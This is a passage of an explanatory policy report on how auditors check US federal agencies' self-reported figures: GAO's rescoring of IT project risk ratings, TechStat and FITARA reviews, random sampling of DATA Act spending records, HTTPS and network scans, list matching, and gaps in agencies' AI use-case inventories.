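Some of GAO's older audits examined the evidence more closely. In 2006 it reviewed the support for 29 of the business cases that agencies send OMB to justify their IT spending, and found weaknesses in all of them. Agencies had to take the cost, schedule and performance data for 21 of the cases from a specified management system, but they did so in line with OMB's standards for only six.

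In October 2009 GAO looked at how 16 investments used earned value, the monthly comparison of work done with money spent. Thirteen had not adopted key practices that make the data reliable. GAO then made its own estimate of the investments' final costs and projected a total overrun of about $3 billion.

A forecast like this is more useful than a color because events can prove it wrong. It also gives Congress a number to compare with the agency's own. But it needs detailed contractor data, and GAO had just found that those data were not handled properly in most of the 16 investments.

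A successful audit can also make its own forecast impossible to check, because the agency may cut the project back after the warning. In January 2011 GAO estimated that the National Archives' electronic records system would overrun by $205 million to $405 million if the agency completed it as first designed. By then OMB had stopped the next year's development money until the agency wrote a strategic plan.

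### What happened to GAO's recommendations

Agencies have carried out about 77% of the 5,300 IT and cybersecurity recommendations that GAO has made since 2010, according to the testimony that GovForum reposted. GAO reported in November 2024 that agencies had carried out all 25 recommendations from the 2016 rescoring audit, yet its next audit again found that CIOs understated risk.

| What GAO asked for in 2016 | Agencies asked | What GAO found in 2026 |
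|---|---|---|
| Consider active risks when rating a project | 8 | GAO did not list this among the causes of mismatches |
| Update ratings as often as OMB requires | 4 | 21 of 53 ratings were late by the agencies' own schedules |
| Make the rating reflect the project's risk | 13 | GAO saw more risk than the CIO in 24 of 53 cases |

The first group of recommendations may have worked. In 2016 GAO gave three reasons why its scores differed from the CIOs', and one was that seven agencies ignored active risks, such as staff losses. In 2026 it gave only two reasons, both about timing, and its scores matched the CIOs' more often. The two audits covered different projects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a single change to what an agency's rating form asks for can have a lasting benefit.

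GAO weakened its recommendation on how often agencies should update their ratings. Its draft told four agencies to update them monthly, as OMB then required. OMB replied that it was about to drop the monthly rule, so GAO asked instead for updates as often as OMB's guidance required. GAO acknowledged that Defense's practice of updating twice a year might comply once the new policy took effect. An agency could therefore satisfy the recommendation without updating its ratings more often.

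The broadest recommendation, to make ratings reflect risk, was the hardest to verify. VA agreed to it in 2016 but still did worst in the 2026 audit. "Implemented" seems to mean that an agency changed a procedure, which is much easier to confirm than whether its ratings became more accurate.

The 2026 audit made 17 recommendations to nine agencies, eight of which had also received recommendations in 2016. Some agencies changed their positions between the two audits. In 2016 Homeland Security accepted the recommendation on accuracy and rejected the one on frequent updates. Bracken reports that in 2026 it accepted the one on timely updates and rejected the one on accuracy. Commerce agreed in 2016 but disagreed in 2026, and Treasury took no position either time.

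OMB has been slower than the agencies to act. In October 2026, GAO wrote that OMB had not yet followed its recommendation to improve oversight of the troubled investments that CIO ratings identify. GAO can only make recommendations, so agencies tend to follow them when doing so is easy or when Congress cares enough to ask again.

### Two assessments of the same agency's security

Under federal information security law, agencies report to OMB on their own cybersecurity each year and their inspectors general evaluate it separately, which gives two assessments of every large agency. Project ratings lack this yearly check, and GAO has rescored them only twice in about ten years.

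The FITARA scorecard gives a rough idea of how far agencies' own security reports differ from their inspectors general's assessments. Until July 2022, its cybersecurity grade combined the inspectors general's marks with OMB's security goals, which rested largely on agencies' own reports. When the scorecard dropped OMB's goals from the grade that month, the number of agencies with a D or an F rose from six to 19.

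That does not mean 13 agencies had misreported their security. OMB's goals covered particular measures, while inspectors general assess an agency's whole security program, so an agency could meet most of the goals and still run a weak program. Some inspectors general may also have changed their marks between the two editions. But a reader who relied on the combined grade would have had a much better impression of federal security than the inspectors general did.

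Comparing an agency's self-rating with its inspector general's rating would be most useful if both came out every year and covered the same questions. An overseer could then learn how much higher the agency usually rates itself and notice when the gap widened. The scorecard no longer allowed this comparison once the data on OMB's goals ran out. The comparison also depends on inspectors general who are independent of the agency and have enough staff.

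### TechStat: one hour on one project

The Federal CIO began holding TechStat sessions in January 2010. OMB chose projects to review because of policy interests, inconsistent Dashboard data, recurring problems or an analyst's concerns. It held the sessions itself through 2011, then required agencies to hold their own.

OMB and a group of agency staff wrote a guide for the agency sessions. The CIO's office uses the Dashboard and other sources to pick a project it believes is underperforming. A team then gathers the performance data and writes an analysis. The CIO and other agency leaders meet for one hour to review the analysis and look for ways to improve the project.

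By December 2010, OMB had held 58 TechStat sessions. According to OMB, the sessions had helped agencies reduce the scope of 11 investments and cancel four. OMB also said that TechStats and its other management reviews had cut the total cost of building and running the systems by $3 billion.

That $3 billion is itself a self-reported figure, which GAO's July 2011 testimony attributes to OMB without a breakdown. The testimony's summary page calls it "savings", a stronger claim than "reduction in life-cycle costs". If an agency plans a $500 million system and cancels it after spending $200 million, life-cycle costs fall by $300 million, but the agency has spent $200 million on a system it will never use and may still need a replacement. Reducing a project's scope also lowers its cost, partly because the agency gets less. Canceling a hopeless project is still the right decision, but the size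 of the cut doesn't measure the value of the review.

The National Archives case is better evidence for TechStats because GAO studied the project separately. OMB's June 2010 session on the electronic records system led to six corrective actions, including the halt to development money. Seven months later, GAO reported that the agency had been unable to spot cost and schedule problems early or correct them in time. OMB had therefore picked a project that was, by GAO's account, in serious trouble.

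The Interior Department's Incident Management, Analysis and Reporting System is a less encouraging case. It was among 26 more high-priority projects that OMB had named by mid-2011. OMB told Interior to deliver it in stages so that 6,000 law enforcement officers would benefit sooner. Between November 2020 and August 2023, Interior rated a system of the same name high risk for at least four quarters in a row. The later problems may be unrelated to the earlier ones, but OMB's intervention did not ensure the project's long-term success.

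TechStats also reached few of the projects that needed attention. In March 2011 the Dashboard showed more than 300 investments, worth almost $20 billion, as yellow or red. Even if each of OMB's 58 sessions had covered a different investment, fewer than one in five would have had a review. GAO audited the sessions in June 2013 and again found that their number was small relative to the number of at-risk investments. The agencies it examined generally followed OMB's guidance in the sessions they held.

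GAO recommended that OMB require a TechStat session for every investment with a red rating. OMB's June 2015 guidance mostly followed this recommendation, requiring a TechStat after three consecutive months at high risk. FITARA, passed six months earlier, allows four quarters at high risk before requiring a review.

### The reviews that the law requires

GAO later checked whether agencies were following the law's more lenient rule. Eight agencies had a total of 17 major investments that stayed red for four straight quarters between 2020 and 2023, and they planned to spend $296 million on those investments in fiscal 2024. By April 2024 the agencies had reviewed nine of the 17, and none of those reviews met every legal requirement.

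| Agency | Investments needing review | Reviewed | CIO and program manager led the review | Recorded a cause, dated actions and an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Homeland Security | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| State | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Five other agencies | 8 | 0 | | |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

Some of the failures were minor. Interior did not set due dates for its corrective actions, but said staff had completed all of them. Others were more serious. State recorded actions for its two investments but no root cause, so a reader cannot tell whether the actions addressed the problem. Homeland Security recorded a root cause for two of its three investments but no actions. Its CIO had delegated the reviews to the chief technology officer, and the department could not show that this officer or the program managers had attended.

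GAO also read the records of 27 review sessions and found that agencies had not consulted the Federal CIO for any of them, although the law requires it.

The five agencies that held no reviews were Labor, Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the US Agency for International Development. All five said they had managed the risks in other ways. Housing and Urban Development, for example, checked the health of its programs every month, but its CIO did not lead those checks. The Small Business Administration said its CIO's office was short of staff. Several agencies complained that OMB's instructions were unclear and outdated. The instructions date from 2011, before the law existed, and some of their links no longer work.

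The Labor Department objected that reviews are costly, laborious and often concern a problem that has already happened. That is partly right, since the law requires a review only after a project has been in trouble for a year, but the delay is a reason to hold reviews earlier, as OMB's three-month rule required. Labor reported in 2024 that it no longer had any high-risk investments. Without a review on record, outsiders cannot tell whether Labor fixed its problem or just changed the rating.

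GAO had found a similar gap before TechStats existed. In June 2009 it reported that 13 of 28 poorly performing projects (46%) had not received an oversight review from a department-level board. In the later audit, agencies had not reviewed eight of 17 (47%). The closeness of the two shares is partly coincidence, because the audits applied different standards to small groups of projects. Still, a White House initiative, a law and two sets of OMB instructions did not produce a clear improvement.

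#### Did the reviewed projects recover?

Agencies had completed three of the nine reviews too recently for GAO to judge the results. Of the other six investments, four improved to medium risk within a year of the review. However, those ratings came from the agencies' own CIOs, who had just reviewed the projects and had a reason to report that the reviews had worked. GAO also did not report how many of the eight unreviewed investments improved over a similar period, so there is no comparison group.

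The remaining two investments, Homeland Security's Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology and Interior's Trust Asset Accounting Management System, stayed at high risk. The law required OMB to refuse them new development money, but it did not. Officials who soften a rating because they fear losing money are therefore guarding against a penalty that OMB did not impose on either of these investments. If that became widely known, CIOs might rate projects more honestly, but a red rating would also put less pressure on anyone to fix the project.

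A bigger problem than missing paperwork is that agencies only have to hold these reviews when their own CIO has rated the project high risk. In April 2015 GAO scored 23 investments red that CIOs had rated green, and those green ratings would not have triggered a review however many quarters they lasted. A review meeting can examine a known problem in depth, but finding problems that a CIO has missed or played down takes another method.

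One such method is independent verification and validation, in which people outside the project team check the work itself. According to MeriTalk, GAO has urged Homeland Security to build this method fully into its engineering guidance, to help manage a $1.6 billion modernization of its financial systems. One part of that modernization was among the 17 high-risk investments.

Nobody has a good estimate of what more reviews would save. GAO said that agencies could save $100 million or more if its recommendations cut duplicative IT spending by even 10% and led agencies to stop failing projects when appropriate, but that it could not give a precise estimate. A single failed project can be expensive, though. MeriTalk reports that Interior's project to modernize an oil and gas data system failed after its cost tripled to $40 million, and contributed to a $19 million productivity shortfall in 2021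 alone.

### Access, staff and follow-up

Auditors get more access on some subjects than on others. Bracken reported in September 2026 that VA did not engage with GAO's audit of DOGE and that the Education Department gave incomplete information. Eight days later GAO published its audit of the CIO ratings, in which VA and Education accepted every recommendation.

Agencies probably cooperate more readily with auditors on routine matters such as risk ratings than on politically charged ones. If so, the published audits make auditors seem better able to check agencies than they are, because auditors get the fewest records on the most sensitive questions.

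Inspectors general work inside the agency and can sometimes get further, as VA's did by reading officials' emails about the training pass rate. Such work is hard to keep up now that their offices are shrinking, and the president's dismissals of inspectors general may make those who remain more cautious.

Shortages also affect the agencies being checked. OMB said it stopped holding the reviews because resources were limited and cybersecurity had to come first. The Commerce Department told GAO that staff losses and tight budgets had affected its yearly portfolio reviews. GAO replied to OMB that the government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and that overseeing it well would help avoid waste. That is a fair answer to OMB as a whole, but it doesn't help an office with too few analysts this year.

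Follow-up has been the weakest of the three. GAO waited ten years to repeat its rescoring, long enough for a CIO's office to change its procedure, lose the staff who understood it and go back to late ratings. GAO could catch that sooner by scoring a small sample every year, say 20 investments chosen after agencies had posted their ratings. The sample would be too small to rank agencies, but teams would know that GAO might compare any rating with the risk register behind it.

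Such checks also require past ratings. GAO found the 17 overdue investments by going through nearly three years of dated ratings on the Dashboard. OMB has said it will keep publishing the data the law requires, but if its new system shows only the current rating, nobody outside government will be able to tell which projects have been rated red for a year.

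## What do samples, scans and matched records catch?

GAO had to form its own opinion to rescore a project's risk, but many other figures have a right answer that an outsider can look up or measure, such as the size of a contract or whether a website encrypts its connections. Auditors have checked random samples of such records and compared one list with another, and engineers have used automated scans of websites and networks. These methods catch wrong entries that agencies had certified as correct. Samples and scans are much worse at finding missing entries, because both start from a list of things to check.

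### Random checks of spending records

The Digital Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014, or DATA Act, made agencies report their spending in a standard format to a public website, USAspending.gov. It also required each agency's inspector general to check the data in three rounds, held in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The records cover all spending, not just IT, but they reach the public in much the same way as IT figures. Staff enter the data, software assembles them and a senior official certifies them.

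GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2022) describes how the inspectors general worked in the last round:

1. They picked a quarter and checked whether the agency's file of awards (contracts, grants and loans) was sound enough to sample. If it wasn't, they sampled from the government-wide contract and grant systems.
2. They drew records at random, or tested every record if there were only a few.
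3. They compared each field in a record, such as the amount or the recipient's address, with the original award documents.
4. They counted a field as incomplete if it was missing, inaccurate if it didn't match, and late if the agency had missed the deadline, which for contracts is three business days. A missing field also counted as inaccurate.
5. They averaged the errors and projected the result to all the agency's records for that quarter.

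The accuracy error rate was 0.1% at the Social Security Administration and 77.6% at the Agriculture Department, where most of the errors were missing fields. Both agencies had submitted and certified their data on time. Under OMB's guidance, certification is supposed to assure readers that the data are valid and reliable, but readers could not use it to tell which agency's data were more accurate.

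Some fields were also much more reliable than others. Twenty inspectors general found accuracy error rates above 15% for the recipient's congressional district, but only four found them for the amount the agency had committed to pay. The same data could therefore be reliable for adding up spending but misleading for mapping it by district.

### How many records are enough?

The inspectors general aimed for a margin of error of no more than 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. In other words, if they drew many samples, about 95 in 100 would give an error rate within 5 points of the true one. The sample size that achieves this for a very long list is:

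n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the 0.5 assumes that half the records are wrong, which is the hardest case to estimate. For a shorter list of N records, the sample can be a little smaller:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the 3,000 entries in a list are wrong. The formula gives a sample size of 384 / (1 + 383 / 3,000), or about 341 entries. If 68 of the 341 are wrong, the error rate for the whole list is about 20%, give or take 4 points.

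The total number of records has surprisingly little effect on how many auditors need to sample. In 2021, five inspectors general each tested 385 records. The Labor Department's sample came from 6,407 records, and the Small Business Administration's came from 3.2 million. Checking a random sample therefore takes little work compared with auditing everything, even for a very large agency.

A sample of 341 can estimate the error rate for the whole list, but it is too small to give a reliable rate for each agency. If 24 agencies had equal shares of the list, the sample would include about 14 entries from each, with a margin of error of around 26 points per agency. Rare but serious errors are also easy to miss. If 30 of the 3,000 entries described a dangerous system as harmless, the sample would contain only three or four of them. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily where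 an error would do the most harm.

Even a large sample can't show what is missing from a list, because auditors can only draw entries that are on it. GAO's *DATA Act* (2020) reports that 37 inspectors general rated their agency's data "higher quality" in the 2019 round, but 10 of those agencies had left data out. One agency's submission omitted almost $10 billion in awards by two of its components. All but one of the inspectors general based their ratings only on what agencies had submitted, so omissions did not lower the score. The other gave a lower rating because two components had left out a lot of data, even though the submitted records had tested well.

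### Did the spending data become more accurate?

The inspectors general's verdicts improved a great deal over the three rounds:

| | 2017 round | 2019 round | 2021 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending data from | January to March 2017 | October to December 2018 | A quarter between April 2020 and March 2021 |
| Inspectors general reporting | 53 | 51 | 57 |
| Favorable verdicts | 15 (28%) | 37 (73%) | 45 (79%) |
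| Test for a favorable verdict | Data generally complete, timely, accurate or of quality | Error rates of 20% or less | At least 85 points out of 100 |
| Accuracy error rates | 25% or more at over half of the 40 that sampled | 20% or less at 42 of 48 | 15% or less at 42 of 56 |

GAO warns against comparing the rounds because the inspectors general changed their methods between them. In Federal News Network's *How well are agencies actually complying with the DATA Act?*, Sean Moulton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, warned that the change before the 2019 round could skew the results.

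How auditors count errors can greatly change the error rate they report. GAO's *DATA Act*, its July 2018 review of the first round in 2017, defines accuracy as the percentage of transactions that are complete and match the source records, so one wrong field makes the whole record count as an error. In 2021 the inspectors general instead averaged the errors across each record's fields. Suppose each record has 40 fields and each field independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The error rate is 2% under the 2021 method and 55% under the 2017 definition, which counts any record with at least one wrong field (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

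GAO's own samples are better evidence of improvement because GAO drew them from the whole government and applied the strict test both times. GAO estimated that 0% to 1% of award records from early 2017 were correct in every field, compared with 24% to 34% of records from July to September 2018. For budget records, the share rose from 56–75% to 84–96%. The ranges don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gains.

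Not all of the improvement came from the agencies, though. In 2017 the Treasury software that assembles the data was pulling wrong or blank values for five fields across the government, including the total obligated so far on a contract. An error like that could make nearly every contract record fail the strict test, however careful the agency had been. In April 2018, shortly before the quarter that GAO sampled next, a Treasury official told GAO that the department had fixed these problems. Even after the gains, about two-thirds or more of award records had at least one field that didn't match.

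Agencies also left less out. GAO found that awards from 39 financial assistance programs were missing from the later data, down from 160, MeriTalk reported. In fiscal 2021, $131.8 billion of the government's $10.1 trillion in spending, or 1.3%, still went unreported, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Data Quality* (2022). The missing spending may not resemble the rest.

In March 2026 GAO still listed gaps and errors in the data. Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*, told a Senate committee about problems with subawards, payments that a grant recipient passes to another organization. In November 2023 GAO had reported that USAspending.gov listed one subaward of $1 quintillion and five others that exceeded U.S. GDP. Grant recipients report these amounts and agencies are supposed to oversee them. OMB clarified that duty in 2024. An automatic check for impossibly large values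 would have stopped all six entries.

The legal requirement for inspectors general to audit the data expired in 2021. GAO asked Congress in March 2022 to extend it, and a bill that would bring the audits back for ten years reached the Senate calendar in November 2025. Without new audits, no agency has a current error rate.

### Scanning websites from outside

In June 2015 OMB ordered agencies to use HTTPS on all their public websites by the end of 2016. HTTPS encrypts the connection, which stops anyone between a visitor and a website from reading or altering the data they exchange. In *HTTPS Everywhere for Government*, Federal CIO Scott (2015) announced the order and a public dashboard to track progress.

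18F, a software team inside GSA, built the dashboard, Pulse, from the official list of .gov addresses and a program that connected to each address and recorded how it responded. Pulse therefore did not rely on agencies to report their own compliance. GSA staff exported the list about once a quarter, according to 18F's *Taking the pulse of the federal government's web presence* (2015). An agency could improve its result only by changing its website, which was what OMB wanted, and anyone with a browser could check a disputed entry.

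18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) compares the main addresses of executive branch websites before and after the order. The share that supported HTTPS rose from around 30% to around 75% in 18 months, and the share that also told browsers to refuse unencrypted connections rose from 2% to 43%. These gains were real, but the order may not have caused all of them, since commercial websites were also adopting HTTPS and 18F had no comparison group.

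Outsiders could also see right away that agencies had missed OMB's deadline to move to HTTPS. FCW's *3 in 10 agency websites miss OMB deadline to migrate to HTTPS* (2017) reported in January that 31% of the roughly 1,200 addresses on Pulse had not finished switching.

The Department of Homeland Security issued its own order in October 2017, with a February 2018 deadline. Marks (2018) reported in *About One-Fourth of Government Web Domains Still Lack Top-Level Encryption* that 54% of civilian government sites had the required protection at the deadline and about 76% had it eight months later. The 54% is lower than 18F's 75% from a year earlier, probably because Homeland Security counted more sites or applied a tougher test, not because agencies removed encryption.

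18F's before-and-after comparison covered about 1,000 main addresses. 18F had also collected about 26,000 subdomains, the separate sites that agencies run beneath a main address, but it had only one snapshot of those. It did not scan military websites. FedScoop's *Three-quarters of executive-branch parent .gov domains now support HTTPS, 18F says* adds that 18F could find no complete government-wide list of subdomains, which agencies can add without telling anyone. The scan was thorough for main addresses because a main .gov address works only if it is in the official registry.

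### Scanning networks from inside

Homeland Security's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program takes automatic measurement much further. Software on agencies' networks finds the connected devices, checks them for known weaknesses and sends the results to a dashboard at the agency, which feeds a federal dashboard. One of the program's goals was to replace some of the security figures that agencies compile by hand. In January 2020 the department estimated that the program would cost $10.9 billion through 2031.

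GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) examined the program at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration, chosen partly because they were further along than most in acquiring the tools. All three said the program had helped them see what was on their networks, including hardware they hadn't known about, but none had an accurate count of its devices. At one agency, the tools had given two or more identifiers to about 40% of the devices in one part of its network.

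Duplicates like these can make a poor result look good. Suppose an agency owns 1,000 devices and its tools cover 700 of them. If the tools count 40% of the 700 twice, the dashboard shows 980 devices, so the agency appears to cover 98%. OMB now expects agencies to report at least 90% of government-supplied equipment through the program, so this agency would seem to pass with 300 devices unmonitored.

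The agencies also had trouble linking devices to the systems they supported, which is how the program tells authorized hardware from unauthorized hardware:

- FAA had about 200 systems and had linked most of its hardware to just six of them. It planned to add about six more, and said that these 12 or so systems together supported all the rest.
- The Indian Health Service had the information in its own documents, but not in a format that the tools could use, and said it lacked the staff to convert it.
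- The Small Business Administration imported the links from a list it kept by hand, and the list was incomplete.

The tools updated automatically as new devices connected, so their data were current, but people still had to supply the information needed to interpret the data. The Small Business Administration had no software inventory in the program because the inventory tool crashed the agency's computers.

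Errors can also enter after measurement, when someone passes the numbers on. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *DOT Information Security Continuous Monitoring Program* (2019) found that the Transportation Department's security figures were inconsistent with those of the FAA, which is part of the department. The FAA had reported that approved scanning tools had checked fewer than 20% of its equipment. The department's chief information security officer said his office had made mistakes in its report to Homeland Security. The department had no procedure for verifying the numbers and no access to the tool the FAA used.

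Homeland Security has since carried out all six recommendations GAO made to it in 2020, including one to make sure each device has a single identifier. But in a survey for GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), 16 of 23 agencies still reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicates. At seven agencies, staff had to decide what the right numbers were and correct the program's data by hand before using them in yearly security reports, and three of those agencies said they had to do so every time.

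Twenty-two of the 23 agencies said the program had helped reduce their exposure to attack. A security team can use an alert about a vulnerable laptop even if the laptop appears twice on the list. But the same data are much less suitable for calculating the percentage of an agency's laptops that are safe, because that requires an accurate total.

### Matching one list against another

Auditors can look for omissions by comparing an agency's list with a second one that someone keeps for another reason. An office that pays invoices, for example, needs a record of every contract whether or not anyone publishes it. GAO has made several such comparisons with USAspending.gov:

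| Compared with | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| The government's contracting database, fiscal 2021 to 2025 | $77.5 billion in flexible Defense Department agreements, known as other transaction agreements, that were not on USAspending.gov |
| The government's consolidated financial statements, fiscal 2022 | 49 of 152 agencies did not report to USAspending.gov |
| Treasury's own financial report, fiscal 2022 | Treasury's COVID-19 commitments were more than $195 billion higher in its report than on USAspending.gov |

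The $195 billion gap shows why a sample alone is not enough. In the 2021 round, Treasury's inspector general had tested 265 of the department's award records, found an accuracy error rate of 5.4% and rated the data "excellent". Both results can be correct, because the two checks covered different periods and different parts of the data. But a reader who knew only the sample's result would have had no reason to expect such a large gap.

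Auditors can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish who is at fault, because it may reflect a gap in the rules as much as a failure by the agency. OMB and Treasury disagreed about whether agencies should report other transaction agreements to USAspending.gov, and the law doesn't mention these agreements. Many of the 49 agencies may not have to report. GAO counted more than 20 of them in the executive branch, which together spent over $5 billion. It also found that neither OMB nor Treasury had clear responsibility for deciding which agencies must report.

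A match between two lists is reassuring only if their data come from different sources. USAspending.gov takes many of its contract details from the government's contracting database, so if a contracting officer types the wrong amount into that database, both will show it. Comparing the two would catch copying errors but not the original mistake, which is why the inspectors general went back to the award documents.

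Auditors can check an agency's AI inventory for missing systems in the same way, by comparing it with contract records and privacy assessments. Contract records show what the agency has bought. Privacy assessments, which agencies generally write when a new system will handle personal information, describe what the system does. However, staff can use a free tool without a contract, contract descriptions may not mention AI, and a system that forecasts equipment failures may not need a privacy assessment. Each source would therefore catch some omissions, but finding none would not prove that the inventory was complete.

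### Estimating what is on neither list

Comparing two lists can also give an estimate of how many items both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations by tagging some fish, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has tags.

As an illustration, suppose an agency's inventory has 150 AI uses. Auditors search its contracts and privacy assessments and find 60, of which 45 are in the inventory. The inventory therefore contains 75% of the uses that the auditors found independently. If it also contains 75% of all the agency's uses, the total is:

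150 × 60 / 45 = 200

The two lists together name 165 different uses (150 + 60 − 45), so about 35 of the estimated 200 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 175 to 225.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a use on one list is as likely as any other use to be on the other list. Lists within a single agency often aren't independent. The same office may compile both, or staff may have used one to write the other. Large, expensive projects tend to appear on every list, while a chatbot that three people use on their own initiative may appear on none. These problems all make the estimate too low. If the agency in the example had another 100 informal uses that could never appear on either list, the auditors would still find 150, 60 and 45 and estimate 200 uses, but the true number would be 300.

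The estimate can also be too high. If an office thinks that reporting a system on one list excuses it from reporting it on the other, the overlap will be too small. Bad matching has the same effect. Suppose the contract records give a product's brand name and the inventory describes what it does, so auditors miss 15 of the 45 matches. The overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 300, though nothing at the agency has changed. Auditors also have to check that everything on the second list meets the inventory's definition of an AI use, or they will count items as omissions that never belonged in the inventory.

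The auditors found 15 uses that were missing from the inventory. Once they confirm that all 15 belong there, they know the agency left out at least that many, whether or not their list is independent of the inventory. A better estimate of the total requires a second source that does not depend on the people who compile the inventory. Auditors could ask staff in randomly chosen offices which AI tools they use, then check how many of those tools are in the inventory. Some staff would forget a tool or not want to mention it, but the survey could catch a chatbot that never needed a contract.

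## How complete and accurate are the AI inventories?

An agency's AI inventory is fairly good evidence that a listed use exists and roughly what it is for, but poor evidence of how much AI the agency uses. Auditors have found uses missing from the inventories of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Small Business Administration (SBA), and part of the growth in the government-wide total comes from changes in what agencies report. The safeguards that agencies say they apply to their riskiest AI are even harder to judge, because no auditor appears to have published a systematic test of whether agencies carried them out.

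### What agencies have to list

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the latest inventories, which agencies had to publish by January 28, 2026. Agencies list AI that they are buying, building, piloting, or regularly using, as well as AI they have retired since the previous inventory. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario, so one product can account for several entries. An agency that is unsure whether to report a use should include it.

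An entry has up to 23 general fields, plus nine on safeguards if the AI is high-impact and deployed. The agency describes the problem it wants the AI to solve, the benefits it expects and what the AI produces. It also gives the stage of development, the start date, the vendor, the training data and whether the AI involves personal information. No field covers how many people use the tool, what it costs or how often it is wrong.

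Some AI never appears on the public lists, or appears only in part:

- **Defense and intelligence.** The Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not have to file inventories. Other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system.
- **Research.** Agencies leave out basic and applied research. They must still list it if they are developing a particular application for their own use, if the AI already influences decisions about individuals, or if they have an approved agreement to put it into operation.
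- **Common office uses.** OMB names 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings and writing code. An agency can report each of these once, however many offices do it, unless the use is high-impact.
- **Sensitive uses.** An agency reports these to OMB but can keep them off the public list if the law allows. It should hide only the details it cannot release, and avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason.

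Defense Department officials reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department. That seems low, since VA, a smaller department, lists about as many. Defense has no public list, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses less AI than expected or just counts it differently.

### Blank fields and entries that were not AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the fiscal 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. GAO found that five of the 20 had given all the information that federal guidance then required for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

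A missing stage matters because most of the listed uses were plans. Agencies reported currently using AI in about 200 of the 1,200 cases.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, and by the summer of 2024 it had not closed any of those recommendations. DHS and VA had each sent GAO their next inventory, but both were still incomplete. EPA said it had updated its list but did not give GAO a copy.

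Deciding what counts as AI also takes some judgment. OMB's definition includes machine learning, however simple, but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. In a 2024 review, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses DHS had listed as AI was not AI. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate. More importantly, GAO found that DHS reviewed uses before listing them but did not confirm that they were AI. DHS has since carried out GAO's recommendation to do so.

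Agencies still leave many fields blank. In its 2024 inventory, DHS did not state whether the AI used personal information for 63% of uses, mostly new or retired projects, according to *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, from the Washington think tank New America. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, another think tank, found that agencies explained who had developed the AI in only about 1,600 of the more than 3,600 entries in the 2025 inventories.

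### Uses that agencies left out

GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reported in May 2026 that SBA had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. SBA's AI inventory for 2021 through 2023 was still empty because the agency believed it had no AI to report. Officials told GAO they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

SBA was therefore almost certainly one of the three agencies that reported no AI in GAO's 2023 audit. GAO relied on the agencies' own inventories for that audit, so it was unlikely to catch an agency that had overlooked its AI.

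SBA then began collecting AI uses from the whole agency and had an internal list of 21 in 2024. It said on its website that it would publish an inventory by that December, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether SBA had sent the list to OMB, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory on March 12, 2026, six weeks late. It listed seven uses with 2025 operational dates. But SBA officials told GAO that none of the seven had end users yet, and that the agency had paused all AI use in March 2025 and not resumed it. OMB's form may partly explain the discrepancy, because it has a single field for the date a use became operational or a pilot began.

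In September 2026, SBA's inspector general found another gap: the agency was running a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans that was not in its inventory (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Bracken connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that SBA signed in January 2026 with Palantir, a data analysis company. Agencies have to update their inventories only once a year, so SBA may not have broken a rule by leaving out a pilot that started after the 2025 list closed, but a reader of the March inventory would not have known about it.

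#### Homeland Security's two lists

DHS's inspector general compared the department's internal inventory with its public reporting and found that DHS had left out 66 uses without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). They included the facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), as Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported. DHS also documented 13 uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

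Records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show a similar gap. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the public inventory listed only 23 of its tools. If all 42 belonged on the public list, it covered 55% of them. But the original 2020 order asked only for nonsensitive uses, so ICE may have had a lawful reason to withhold some. The inspector general's finding is stronger evidence of a reporting failure because it concerns uses that DHS withheld without a formal justification.

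DHS later disclosed much more. DHS (2024) stated that it had reviewed its undisclosed sensitive uses again and could now publish at least some information about every use that OMB's rules covered. Its inventory grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active uses in 2024, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The increase included both AI that DHS had recently begun using and existing AI that the public had not known about.

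People found both agencies' omissions by comparing the public inventory with another source, such as an internal list, court records or interviews with staff. The internal list is the easiest to check but can also be incomplete, as SBA's was when it covered only one office. Because auditors have made these comparisons at very few agencies, nobody has a good estimate of how much the inventories miss across government.

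### Why the totals jump

The government-wide total has fluctuated far too much to be a measure of AI use:

| Inventory | Uses reported | Who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | About 1,200 | 20 large civilian agencies |
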